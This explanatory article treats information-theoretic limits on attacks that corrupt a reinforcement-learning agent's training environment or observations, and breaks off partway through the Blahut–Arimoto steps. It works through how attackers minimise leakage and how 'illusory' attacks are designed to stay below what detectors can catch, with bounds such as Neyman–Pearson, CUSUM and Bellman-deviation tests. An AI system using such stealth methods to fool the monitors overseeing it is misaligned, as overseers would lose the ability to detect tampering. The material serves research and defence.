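# Information-theoretic limits on corrupting an agent's training environment

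## The learner, the true environment and the one it is shown

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to choose actions by trying them in an environment and collecting rewards. Developers often train an agent in one environment, such as a simulator, and then use it in another that the first is supposed to resemble. Suppose someone else controls the training environment and can change how it responds to the agent's actions. How much can that person limit what the agent learns about the environment where it will be used, and how much reward must the agent lose as a result?

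Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, frame this question using information theory, the mathematics of how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another. They point out that most earlier attacks followed a fixed rule, and a victim who works out the rule can reverse it. Their attacker instead chooses at random what to show the victim.

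### Environments, policies and regret

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

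Rewards arrive over time, so an MDP also needs a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step the agent has to wait for it. The value of a policy π from a state s is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. If X is the kernel, the value satisfies

$$V_X^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'} X(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\big[\,r(s,s')+\gamma V_X^{\pi}(s')\,\big].$$

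The value of a state is the expected reward of the next move plus the discounted value of the state that move leads to. For a given kernel and policy, this gives one linear equation for each state.

Regret is the value an agent loses by not following the best policy for the true kernel. It can differ between starting states. Lu and colleagues take the largest loss over all starting states and then average it over the possible kernels.

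One of their environments is small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, a and b, and a discount factor of 0.9. The reward per step is 0.95 for staying in state 1, 0.3 for moving from 1 to 0, 0.15 for moving from 0 to 1, and 0.06 for staying in state 0. The best policy is to get to state 1 and stay there, but which actions do this depends on which of two candidate transition kernels applies. Under X₁, action a moves the agent to the other state and action b keeps it where it is. X₂ swaps the effects of the two actions.

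If X₁ is true, the best policy is a in state 0 and b in state 1. From state 1 it earns 0.95 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. From state 0 its total is 0.15 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.7. Now suppose the agent instead follows the policy that is best under X₂, which is b in state 0 and a in state 1. An agent that starts in state 0 stays there and earns a total of 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. An agent that starts in state 1 moves to state 0 after one step and earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.84. The regret is 8.1 from state 0 and 8.66 from state 1. The overall regret is the larger of these, 8.66, which is about nine tenths of the 9.5 that the best policy earns from state 1.

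### The order of events

The model that Lu and colleagues propose runs in four steps.

1. Chance selects a true kernel X from a prior, a list of the possible kernels with the probability of each. X then stays fixed.
2. Before training begins, the attacker, who knows X, draws a kernel Y with probabilities P(Y|X). These probabilities form the attack channel. Showing some kernels may cost the attacker more than showing others, and the attacker may have a limited budget.
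3. The agent trains in an environment that behaves according to Y, the shown kernel.
4. The agent's policy goes into use under X.

The attacker can carry out the second step in ordinary ways. In one experiment, it changes a simulator setting, the probability that the agent slips sideways when it tries to move. In another, it relabels the states so that the agent sees state 1 whenever it is in state 0. This amounts to rearranging the rows and columns of the kernel.

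The attacker draws Y only once for a given X. If it drew a new Y in every episode, the agent could eventually identify X from how often each kernel appeared, unless the attacker used exactly the same probabilities for every X.

The fourth step also assumes that the agent stops learning when training stops. This is a strong assumption in the two-state environment, where a single move under the true kernel would be enough to tell X₁ from X₂. Lu and colleagues contrast their setting with Bayesian methods in which the agent revises its beliefs as it acts. They assume instead that the agent's belief about the kernel stays ambiguous throughout training, and that the resulting policy must be used without further changes.

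They explain the idea with a story about air defence. An observer has to judge which of two situations is real and thinks them equally likely. The display shows one or the other with equal chances, whichever is real. Write X₁ and X₂ for the situations and Y₁ and Y₂ for the matching displays. When Y₁ appears, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(X_1\mid Y_1)=\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.5}=0.5.$$

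The observer began at 50/50 and is still at 50/50. Knowing exactly how the attacker operates makes no difference, because the display carries no information about the true situation. If the display instead always showed the wrong situation, an observer who knew this could reverse it and be right every time.

### Counting what remains in bits

All the displays that are right some of the time fall between the coin-flip display and the reversed one, and information theory provides a scale for comparing them.

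Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. For a quantity X whose values have probabilities p(x), it is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits when the logarithm has base 2. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit. If one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if one outcome is certain it is zero.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose X is one of two equally likely situations and Y is a display that is right nine times out of ten. Whichever situation the display shows, the observer gives it a 90% probability, so H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits.

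Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Here the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. When X is the true kernel and Y the shown one, the mutual information is the attack's leakage, or how much information the training environment still carries about the real one. A display that is right three times in four leaks 0.19 bits, and the coin-flip display leaks none. The display that is always wrong leaks the full bit, as much as an honest one, because mutual information measures how strongly X and Y depend on each other, regardless of whether Y is true.

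A further quantity compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of P from Q is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence of a 90/10 distribution from a 50/50 one is 0.53 bits, while the divergence of 50/50 from 90/10 is 0.74 bits. The figure of 0.53 also appeared earlier because mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the belief after seeing Y from the belief before, and in this example the belief went from 50/50 to 90/10. KL divergence also measures how detectable an attack is, by comparing what a learner sees with and without the attack.

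What can the agent do about low leakage? With no other access to X, very little, and the reason is a basic theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let Z be anything that the agent computes from its training: an estimate of the kernel, the weights of a neural network, a finished policy. Z may involve the agent's own random choices, but it depends on X only through Y. Then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y).$$

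The inequality follows from writing the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways, as I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) and as I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Once Y is known, Z adds nothing about X, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

So a longer training run or a better algorithm helps the agent learn Y, but the agent can learn about X only from the information Y contains about it. In the coin-flip case, an agent that trains forever will know the shown kernel perfectly and still give 50/50 odds on the true one.

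This holds only if Y is the agent's only source of information about X. The agent would have a second source if it also had an old log from the real environment, or if the attacker altered only the transitions and the training rewards still came from the true kernel. The bound would then no longer apply, so an attacker has to remove every such source to get the guarantee.

The inequality also does not involve reward. If the same policy is best under every kernel in the prior, an agent that learns nothing about X loses no reward. Lu and colleagues need a separate theorem to derive a lower bound on regret from missing information.

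### An informed learner and a trusting one

How much damage an attack does depends on how the agent interprets the kernel it sees. An informed learner knows the prior and the attack channel. It computes the posterior P(X|Y), the probability of each true kernel X given the shown kernel Y, and picks the policy with the smallest expected regret. A trusting learner assumes Y is the true kernel and picks the best policy for it.

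Lu and colleagues' regret bound concerns the informed learner. In their experiment with a small grid world, though, they calculate the regret of a trusting learner, which simply uses the policy it learned under the shown kernel.

The two-state environment brings out the difference. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are equally likely and that the agent must name one action for each state. Working through the possible policies gives these average regrets:

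| What the attacker shows | Leakage | Informed learner | Trusting learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true kernel | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Always the other kernel | 1 bit | 0 | 8.66 |
| Either kernel, by a fair coin | 0 bits | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Always X₁ | 0 bits | 4.33 | 4.33 |

An attacker that always lies in the same way causes the trusting learner a severe loss but causes the informed learner none. Randomising with a coin flip reduces the trusting learner's loss, because that learner then sees the true kernel half the time, but it gives the informed learner a large loss of 4.33 (about 4.2 if the agent may also randomise its actions). The best attack therefore depends on which learner the attacker faces.

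The last row of the table shows that fixed attacks, like random ones, can be impossible to reverse. Always showing X₁ is a constant decoy, an attack that displays the same kernel whatever the true one is. No one can reverse it, because both true kernels lead to the same display. A victim can undo a fixed rule only if the rule sends different true kernels to different shown ones.

The informed learner serves as a limit on how well any victim can do. It knows the attacker's exact probabilities, which real victims seldom do, and makes the best possible use of Y, so no other learner that has only Y to go on can have a lower expected regret. Lu and colleagues call their attack "invincible" in the sense that no such learner can avoid a loss that the informed learner cannot. The attack doesn't necessarily do more damage than others to an ordinary victim, and in the second row of the table a much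 cruder attack does twice as much.

### Attacks on training and attacks during use

Much of the research on attacks against reinforcement learning concerns a later stage, after the agent has learned its policy, when the attacker interferes with what it observes as it acts. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) describes how an agent can take poor actions when its observations deviate from the true states. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concerns agents that act on images, where small changes to the picture are enough to mislead them.

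In that setting the policy may be good for the real environment, but it receives false inputs. If the attacker stops, the agent goes back to acting well. In the training-time model, the agent sees its true state after deployment but still chooses badly, even if the attacker is gone, because it learned a policy for a different environment.

The two kinds of attack differ more in timing than in what the attacker alters. The state-relabelling attack of Lu and colleagues alters only observations, but it does so during training and keeps the same relabelling throughout an episode. To the agent, a consistent relabelling looks just like a different kernel. An attack during use need not be consistent and can apply a different distortion at every step.

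### The standing of the preprint

The University of Iowa, where two of the three authors work, lists the paper by Lu and colleagues as a preprint posted on 15 October 2025, with no journal or conference. Lai's (2026) CV, dated March, doesn't list it among his published or accepted journal papers or his recent conference papers. The CV does list a related article with Lu and Xu on camouflage attacks against multi-agent systems, published in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in 2026. Neither document mentions a later version of the preprint.

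*Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July, is a different piece of work, although it could be mistaken for the published version because its title is similar and all three authors contributed to it. The slides cover MDPs whose kernel a second decision-maker can adjust, subject to a penalty, to help the agent earn more reward. In their test case, the target that a simulated robot arm has to reach is moved. No attacker hides the true kernel.

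As far as these records show, no referee has approved the preprint's theorems or numbers, so each needs checking. The two-state values are correct. If the agent uses the policy that is best for one kernel and each kernel is true half the time, its expected value is (8.7 + 0.6)/2 = 4.65 from state 0 and (9.5 + 0.84)/2 = 5.17 from state 1, matching the figures Lu and colleagues give.

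## Size of the change, visibility and information left

Neither the coin-flip attack nor the constant decoy leaks any information, but they look very different to someone who watches many training runs. Under the coin flip, both kernels appear about equally often, as they would without an attacker, while the decoy shows the same kernel every time. So an attack can leak nothing and still be easy to notice. How much the attacker has to change is separate from both leakage and visibility.

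The size of the change, its visibility and the information left can all be measured from one table of joint probabilities p(X,Y), which has a row for each true kernel X and a column for each shown kernel Y.

The manipulation cost concerns the cells where X and Y differ. Lu and colleagues write C(X→Y) for the cost of showing Y when X is true, and they require the average cost to stay within the budget:

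$$\mathbb{E}_{p(X,Y)}\,C(X\to Y)\le B.$$

The definition doesn't specify the cost function, which could count changes or assign higher costs to larger differences between kernels. Because the limit applies to the average cost, an attacker that usually shows the truth can occasionally make a high-cost change. In the examples below, every change has a cost of one, so the expected cost is the probability that the display is false.

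An observer sees only the shown kernel in each of many runs. In honest runs, each kernel appears with its prior probability, and in attacked runs, it appears with probability equal to its column total. Detectability for this observer is the KL divergence between these two distributions, so it depends on the attack only through the column totals.

Leakage, I(X;Y), depends on how the rows differ from one another. If the attacker's probability of showing each kernel is the same whatever the truth is, leakage is zero, even if the column totals look odd.

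### Limits on every detector

Let P₀ be the distribution of an observer's data without an attack and P₁ the distribution with one. A detector sorts each possible observation q into "attack" or "no attack". It raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a real attack with probability β. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, the best detector computes the log-likelihood ratio

$$\log\frac{P_0(q)}{P_1(q)}$$

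and decides "no attack" whenever the ratio reaches a chosen threshold. No other detector with the same miss rate raises fewer false alarms. A higher threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms.

When there is no attack, the average of this ratio is exactly the KL divergence D(P₀‖P₁). Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, used this link to study hidden messages, where a prison warden has to decide whether an innocent-looking letter contains a secret one. The warden's two error rates must satisfy

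$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;D(P_0\,\|\,P_1).$$

The left side is the KL divergence between the detector's verdicts without and with an attack. It cannot exceed the right side because the detector computes its verdict from the data, and no computation can increase a KL divergence. The data-processing inequality for mutual information is similar.

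This bound applies to every possible detector. If the false-alarm rate α is zero, the miss rate β is at least 2 to the power −D. At a divergence of 0.1 bits, a detector that never raises a false alarm catches at most about 7% of attacks, and one that raises false alarms 3% of the time catches at most about 14%.

A second bound uses the total variation distance, which *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An alarm is an event, so a detector's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a divergence of 0.1 bits, the limit is 0.19. Pinsker's inequality becomes useless for large divergences, where the Bretagnolle–Huber limit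 of √(1 − e^(−D)) is tighter. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives 1.594 nats as the point where the two limits cross.

A small divergence protects the attacker only while observations are few. If the divergence is D bits per observation, it grows to nD over n independent observations, and the bounds on total variation in *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) loosen accordingly. By Stein's lemma, the best achievable miss rate then shrinks roughly like 2 to the power −nD, for any fixed ceiling on false alarms. An attack with a divergence of 0.01 bits per observation is almost undetectable at first, but after a thousand observations the total is 10 bits and the best detector's miss rate is on the order of one in a thousand. It therefore matters greatly whether a limit on detectability applies to each step or to the whole record.

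The best detector also requires both the unaltered distribution and the attacker's. Real observers seldom know the attacker's, and a learner trained only in an altered environment may lack the unaltered one too.

### Altered actions and the rate of evidence

Researchers designing attacks on reinforcement learning have often limited the size of each change, hoping that small changes would go unnoticed. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, argue that such limits don't guarantee this. In their setting, the attacker replaces the agent's chosen action a with another action ā, and the agent sees only the state that follows. The agent calculates its reward from the state and the action it meant to take, so the rewards don't reveal the substitution.

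A tiny substitution can be obvious in this setting. If the environment has no randomness, even a slightly different action may lead to a state that the agent's own action could never have produced. A large substitution can be invisible if both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities. Russo and Proutiere therefore compare distributions of next states. Write P(s,a) for the honest distribution after action a in state s, and P^φ(s,a) for the distribution under an attack φ. The information rate is

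$$I(\pi,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[D\big(P^{\phi}(s,a)\,\|\,P(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

averaged over the states and actions that occur during the attack. It is the average amount of evidence of an attack that each step gives the agent.

The rate controls how long detection takes. Suppose the attack starts at an unknown moment and the agent wants false alarms to be at least T̄ steps apart on average. For large T̄, the expected delay before the agent detects the attack, in the worst case, is at least about

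$$\frac{\ln \bar T}{I}.$$

A standard procedure called CUSUM (cumulative sum) reaches this limit asymptotically. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios in favour of an attack, resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. With one false alarm per million steps, the delay is about 140 steps at a rate of 0.1 nats and about 1,400 steps at 0.01 nats.

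An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore minimises the agent's reward subject to a limit on I. Russo and Proutiere make this problem solvable by replacing I with an upper bound, and show that the best attack under that bound is generally randomised. Random substitution mixes several next-state distributions, and the mixture's KL divergence from the honest distribution is no greater than the average divergence of its components.

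In a simulated inventory problem, an agent managed a stock of goods under uncertain demand. For a similar loss of reward, the randomised attack took roughly three times as long to detect as an attack that limited only the size of the substitutions. A deterministic attack with a penalty for detectability had an information rate of either about 0.56 or zero, depending on the penalty.

Their calculations can also help a defender. A linear program finds the least detectable attack, measured by that upper bound, that pushes the agent's average reward below a given level. A designer can then compare policies by how detectable an attacker would have to become to do a certain amount of harm. They also show that the loss of value is at most 2γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest total variation distance between the effects of two actions in the same state, where R is the largest possible reward. This bound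 is loose, since with γ = 0.9 and R = 1 the multiplier is 180, although no policy's value can exceed 10.

Control engineers also use Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) describes it as a general measure of how well one can distinguish attacked systems from attack-free ones. A defender can increase the divergence. The controller in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) picks inputs that, within safety limits, maximise the divergence between what it expects to see with a sound sensor and with a corrupted one, so that evidence builds up faster.

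### Honest frequencies and a false display

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, put a ceiling on the divergence of the whole record. They study attacks on observations during use. Let ρ₀ be the distribution of the agent's full sequence of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ_ν the distribution under attack ν. An ε-illusory attack minimises the agent's reward subject to

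$$D(\rho_0\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\varepsilon.$$

The honest distribution is the first argument of the divergence, as in Cachin's work on steganography, while Russo and Proutiere put the attacked distribution first. If ε is zero, the attack is a "perfect" illusory attack and no detector can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates are then one half, but the rates only have to add up to one. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and misses every attack.

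A one-step example shows how a perfect illusory attack differs from an ordinary one. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent sees a display of the state and chooses between two actions, each of which is right in one state. An ordinary attacker always displays the wrong state, so state 1 appears two thirds of the time instead of one third, which an observer can notice. The perfect illusory attacker always displays state 2 when the true state is 1, but displays the wrong state only half the time when the true state is 2. The three possible outcomes (1 shown as 2, 2 shown as 1, and 2 shown as 2) each have probability 1/3, so state 1 still appears one third of the time.

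| True state | Display shows 1 | Display shows 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The column totals match the honest frequencies exactly, so no number of displays will ever expose the attack. The rows differ, however, and the display therefore still carries information. Franzmeyer and colleagues were not concerned with leakage, and the following calculation is not theirs. Before the display appears, the uncertainty about the state is 0.92 bits. If the display shows 1, the state is certainly 2 and no uncertainty remains. If it shows 2, which happens two thirds of the time, the two states are equally likely and one full bit remains. The leakage is

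$$I = 0.92-\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1\approx 0.25\ \text{bits}.$$

An observer who knows the attack can use this quarter of a bit. Franzmeyer and colleagues give expected returns of 1 without an attack, 0 under the ordinary attack and 1/6 under the perfect illusory one. If a wrong action earns nothing, these figures imply a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1 and 1/2 for the right action in state 2. An observer who trusts the display earns 1/6. An informed observer earns 5/6 by doing the opposite of what the display suggests. A display of 1 proves that the state is 2, and after a display of 2 it is worth betting on state 1 because its reward is larger. Without any display, the best an observer could do is bet on state 1 every time, which earns 2/3.

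The same calculation for other displays gives this comparison, where each false display costs one unit:

| Display | Expected cost | D(honest‖attacked) | Leakage | Trusting observer earns | Informed observer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true state | 0 | 0 | 0.92 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Always the wrong state | 1 | 0.33 bits | 0.92 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect illusory attack | 0.67 | 0 | 0.25 bits | 0.17 | 0.83 |
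| Random, with honest frequencies | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Always state 2 | 0.33 | infinite | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

(The 0.33 bits in the second row equal 0.23 nats, about twice the 0.11 that Franzmeyer and colleagues report from their own numerical test of the example.)

The constant decoy in the last row is the smallest change in the table and leaves no information about the true state, but it is the most visible attack. Its divergence is infinite because honest displays show state 1 a third of the time and the decoy never does, so seeing state 1 once would rule out the decoy. While the decoy is in use, evidence against an honest display accumulates more slowly, at 0.58 bits per run. An observer who knows the prior can calculate that an honest display would show state 2 twenty times in a row with a probability of about 0.0003.

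The same applies to whole kernels. If X₁ and X₂ are equally likely and an attacker always shows X₁, an auditor who looks at ten separate training runs will see X₁ in all ten, which has a probability of one in 1,024 without an attack. The agent in any one run sees only X₁, which had an even chance of appearing anyway.

Detecting the decoy helps a trusting observer, who in the example earns 0.33 by believing the decoy and 0.67 by betting on the prior instead. It doesn't help an informed observer, who already relies on the prior.

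An attacker can avoid both leakage and detection with a random display that is independent of the truth and keeps the honest frequencies, as in the fourth row. This requires a larger change than the decoy. If the size of the change is limited, the attacker may be able to avoid only leakage or only detection.

### Detectors and human viewers

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested illusory attacks on four then-standard simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum, and making two jointed figures run or hop (HalfCheetah and Hopper). The agent had a detector trained on unattacked episodes, with a CUSUM rule set to give false alarms in about 3% of them. They compared these attacks with SA-MDP, an earlier attack that limits only the size of each change to the observations. The table gives the share of episodes the detector flagged, followed by the agent's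 reward.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

SA-MDP and the ε-illusory attack had the same size limit here, 0.2 on observations scaled to a maximum of 1. The detector flagged SA-MDP almost every time, but it flagged the ε-illusory attack hardly more often than normal episodes. The perfect illusory attack had a limit five times as large and still looked normal. Staying hidden made the attacks less damaging in every task. The reduction was almost zero in CartPole, but it removed most of the damage in Hopper, where the perfect attack left the agent with about 70% of its normal reward.

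Making the agent more robust could not replace detection when the changes were large. Two standard methods, randomised smoothing and training against an adversary, improved average performance under attack by 61% and 10% when the size limit was 0.05, but by only 15% and 8% when it was 0.2.

These results show that the attacks evaded one detector, which is weaker than showing that their divergence was small. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the ε-illusory attacks to that detector's sensitivity. During training, they also replaced the divergence with the squared gap between each observation and a prediction made from the previous one. An attack that reproduced the honest distribution would set off the detector about 3% of the time, as the perfect attack does, so the zero rate for HalfCheetah could itself make an observer of many episodes suspicious.

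The perfect attacks are undetectable but easy to reverse. They first show the victim the mirror image of the true starting state, then simulate what the victim's actions would have done from there. A victim who knew this could flip the first observation back and recover the true starting state exactly.

Ten graduate students watched short clips of the pendulum and the cart and marked the ones that seemed to show a different system from the introductory video. They marked 81% of clips under SA-MDP, 83% under another size-limited attack, 32% under the illusory attack and 34% with no attack. The last two figures do not differ significantly, but a study with ten viewers could miss a moderate difference, and viewers who marked a third of normal clips are not very sensitive detectors. The cart clips were also only ten frames long.

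Later researchers have used a somewhat different form of the attack as a baseline. *CIVA* (2026) studies agents that act on images, and its version of the "illusory" attack penalizes the visual distance between each altered frame and a plausible clean one. A distance between single frames is closer to a size limit than to a divergence over whole records, so results for this version provide little evidence about statistical detectability.

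### Checking observations against learned values

All of these detection limits assume an observer who knows what uncorrupted data look like. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) instead study an agent that has no model of the environment, only an estimate of each action's value in each state.

Their attacker begins with no knowledge of the system either. It first eavesdrops for t_b steps to estimate the transition kernel. Then it cuts the agent off, takes control of the real system and sends the agent false states generated from that estimate. Before the attack, the agent has t_a steps in the real environment to learn its values.

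The agent can use the Bellman equation as a check. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V(s) be the value of the best action in s. For correct values, Q(s,a) equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. So whenever the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it records the Bellman deviation

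$$d=Q(s,a)-r-\gamma V(s').$$

The agent then averages these deviations separately for each state-action pair. In the real environment, the averages would tend to zero if the agent's values were exact. If the values may be wrong by up to ε̄, each average can differ from zero by at most (1 + γ)ε̄ in the long run. The agent declares an attack when any average exceeds that amount.

Under attack, the attacker's errors about the kernel add a further shift to each average. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest shift over all pairs of state and action the minimum value drift, Φ. The agent's own errors can hide up to (1 + γ)ε̄ of it, so every average is at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε̄ in size. This is certain to exceed the alarm threshold if

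$$\Phi>2(1+\gamma)\bar\varepsilon.$$

When this condition holds, the test detects the attack and avoids false alarms with a probability that approaches one as observations accumulate.

In the two-state environment from the previous section, suppose X₁ is the real kernel and the attacker wrongly simulates X₂. The swapped transitions shift the averages by 0.81 in state 0 and 1.37 in state 1, so Φ is 0.81. With γ = 0.9, the condition holds if the agent's values are accurate to within 0.21. If the attacker has learned most of the kernel and gets the transitions wrong only a tenth of the time, Φ falls to 0.081 and the agent needs values accurate to within 0.021.

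The condition is specific to this test. It uses the smallest drift because the agent may follow any policy, including one that visits only the pairs where drift is smallest. An agent that often visits a pair with a large drift can detect the attack even when the condition fails. The test also misses errors that leave the expected reward and future value unchanged, because they produce no drift. A detector that tracked the transitions could notice some of those errors.

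Rani and Franceschetti then work out how much learning the agent needs. The attacker's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t_b, and the agent's in proportion to 1/√t_a. To keep the second small enough relative to the first, t_a must grow in proportion to t_b. Their formula is

$$t_a=\Theta\!\left(\frac{t_b\,(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\right),$$

where Θ means "grows in proportion to". The factor in front of t_b depends heavily on the discount factor. It is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in their simulations, and about 3,600 for γ = 0.9.

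The simulations used a random walk over eleven positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as the formula predicts.

Two steps in the proofs are weaker than the claims they support. Rani and Franceschetti say that every detection algorithm needs an amount of learning at least proportional to t_b, but their proof assumes the condition for their own test, so it doesn't cover other detectors. Guaranteeing detection with their own test requires a lower bound on the drift, but the theorem they rely on gives only an upper bound.

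An attacker that is active only part of the time is harder to catch. If it attacks during a fraction f of the steps, the condition becomes fΦ > 2(1 + γ)ε̄, so if it attacks half as often, the agent's values must be twice as accurate.

The attacker in Lu and colleagues' paper needs no such learning period, and its victim never gets one in the real environment. An agent that trains entirely under the shown kernel learns values that fit that kernel, so its Bellman deviations average zero however false the kernel is. The deviations would show the mismatch only after deployment. For example, if an agent trained under X₁ and then acted under X₂, its first move from state 1 would be worth 1.37 less than it expected.

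## Revealing as little as possible on a limited budget

With a large enough budget, an attacker can always bring leakage down to zero. With a smaller one, it has to choose which false displays are worth their cost. Lu and colleagues state this as a minimisation problem:

$$L(B)=\min_{P(Y\mid X)} I(X;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,C(X\to Y)\le B.$$

L(B) is the lowest leakage that a budget of B allows. Lu and colleagues write it as a minimum over the joint distribution p(X,Y), but the attacker can choose only the attack channel P(Y|X), because the prior fixes how often each true kernel occurs.

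### The same problem in data compression

Shannon posed this problem for lossy compression in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959). Lossy compression describes a picture or a recording in fewer bits than an exact copy needs. A distortion measure d(x,y) gives the penalty for reproducing x as y. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between the original and the reproduction, among all channels with an average distortion of at most D. Replacing d with C and D with B turns R(D) into L(B). Shannon and the textbook by Cover and Thomas both describe the distortion as a "cost".

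The sender wants the reproduction to carry few bits to save storage or bandwidth, and it limits distortion to keep the quality acceptable. The attacker also wants its display to carry few bits, but the reason is that they would help the victim. It limits changes because each one uses up some of its budget.

In compression, engineers can generally approach R(D) only by encoding long sequences together. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a code that stores two fair coin tosses in one bit. It keeps the first toss and assumes the second matches it. This takes half a bit per toss and gets a quarter of the tosses wrong on average. No other one-bit code for two tosses gets fewer wrong, although R(0.25) is only 0.19 bits per toss. The attacker doesn't face this gap, because the conditional probabilities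 that solve the minimisation are the attack. The attacker only has to draw one display from the row for the true kernel.

A learner can also solve the same problem for its own benefit, choosing what to leave unlearned instead of having an attacker choose. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods in which the unknown MDP is the source and the agent picks a simplified MDP to learn instead. The distortion is the largest squared gap between the action values of the two MDPs. The agent accepts some distortion because the simplified MDP takes fewer bits to identify.

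### Why the first changes remove the most information

L(B) never rises as B grows, because every attack that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. The curve is convex, so it falls steeply at first and then levels off.

To see why, suppose an attacker has the best channel for a budget of 0.2 and the best one for 0.6. Before each run, it tosses a fair coin, independent of X, to choose which channel to use. Its average budget use is 0.4. If the learner could see the result of the toss, the leakage would be the average of L(0.2) and L(0.6). Hiding the result cannot give the learner more information, so L(0.4) is at most that average. The same argument works for any two budgets and any coin bias.

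If the truth is the only free display, the curve starts at L(0) = H(X). It reaches zero when the attacker can afford to make the display independent of the truth. In that case every true kernel has the same row of display probabilities, Q(y), and the expected cost is

$$\sum_y Q(y)\Big[\sum_x p(x)\,C(x\to y)\Big].$$

The term in square brackets is the average cost of always showing y. The whole expression is a weighted average of these costs, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. So for any prior and cost function, no attack with zero leakage has a lower average cost than the least costly constant decoy.

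### The best channel and how to compute it

Between the two ends of the curve, the best channel has a specific form. The usual method for a minimisation with a constraint is to minimise

$$I(X;Y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,C(X\to Y)$$

for some number λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on manipulation. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(y|x) to zero, with every row required to sum to one, gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{Q(y)\,2^{-\lambda C(x\to y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

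Here Q(y) is the overall frequency of display y, and Z(x) is the number that makes the row for x sum to one. The attacker starts from the overall frequencies and reduces the weight of each display exponentially in its cost. If λ is zero, all rows are identical and nothing leaks. If λ is very large, only displays with zero cost keep any significant weight. Krishnamachari derives this for two symbols and shows that λ is minus the slope of the curve, or the number of bits of leakage that one more unit of budget would remove.

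The formula is circular because the channel and Q depend on each other. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm handles this by updating each in turn while holding the other fixed.

1. Choose a value of λ and a starting guess for Q, such as equal frequencies for all displays.
2. Compute the channel P(y|x) from the formula.
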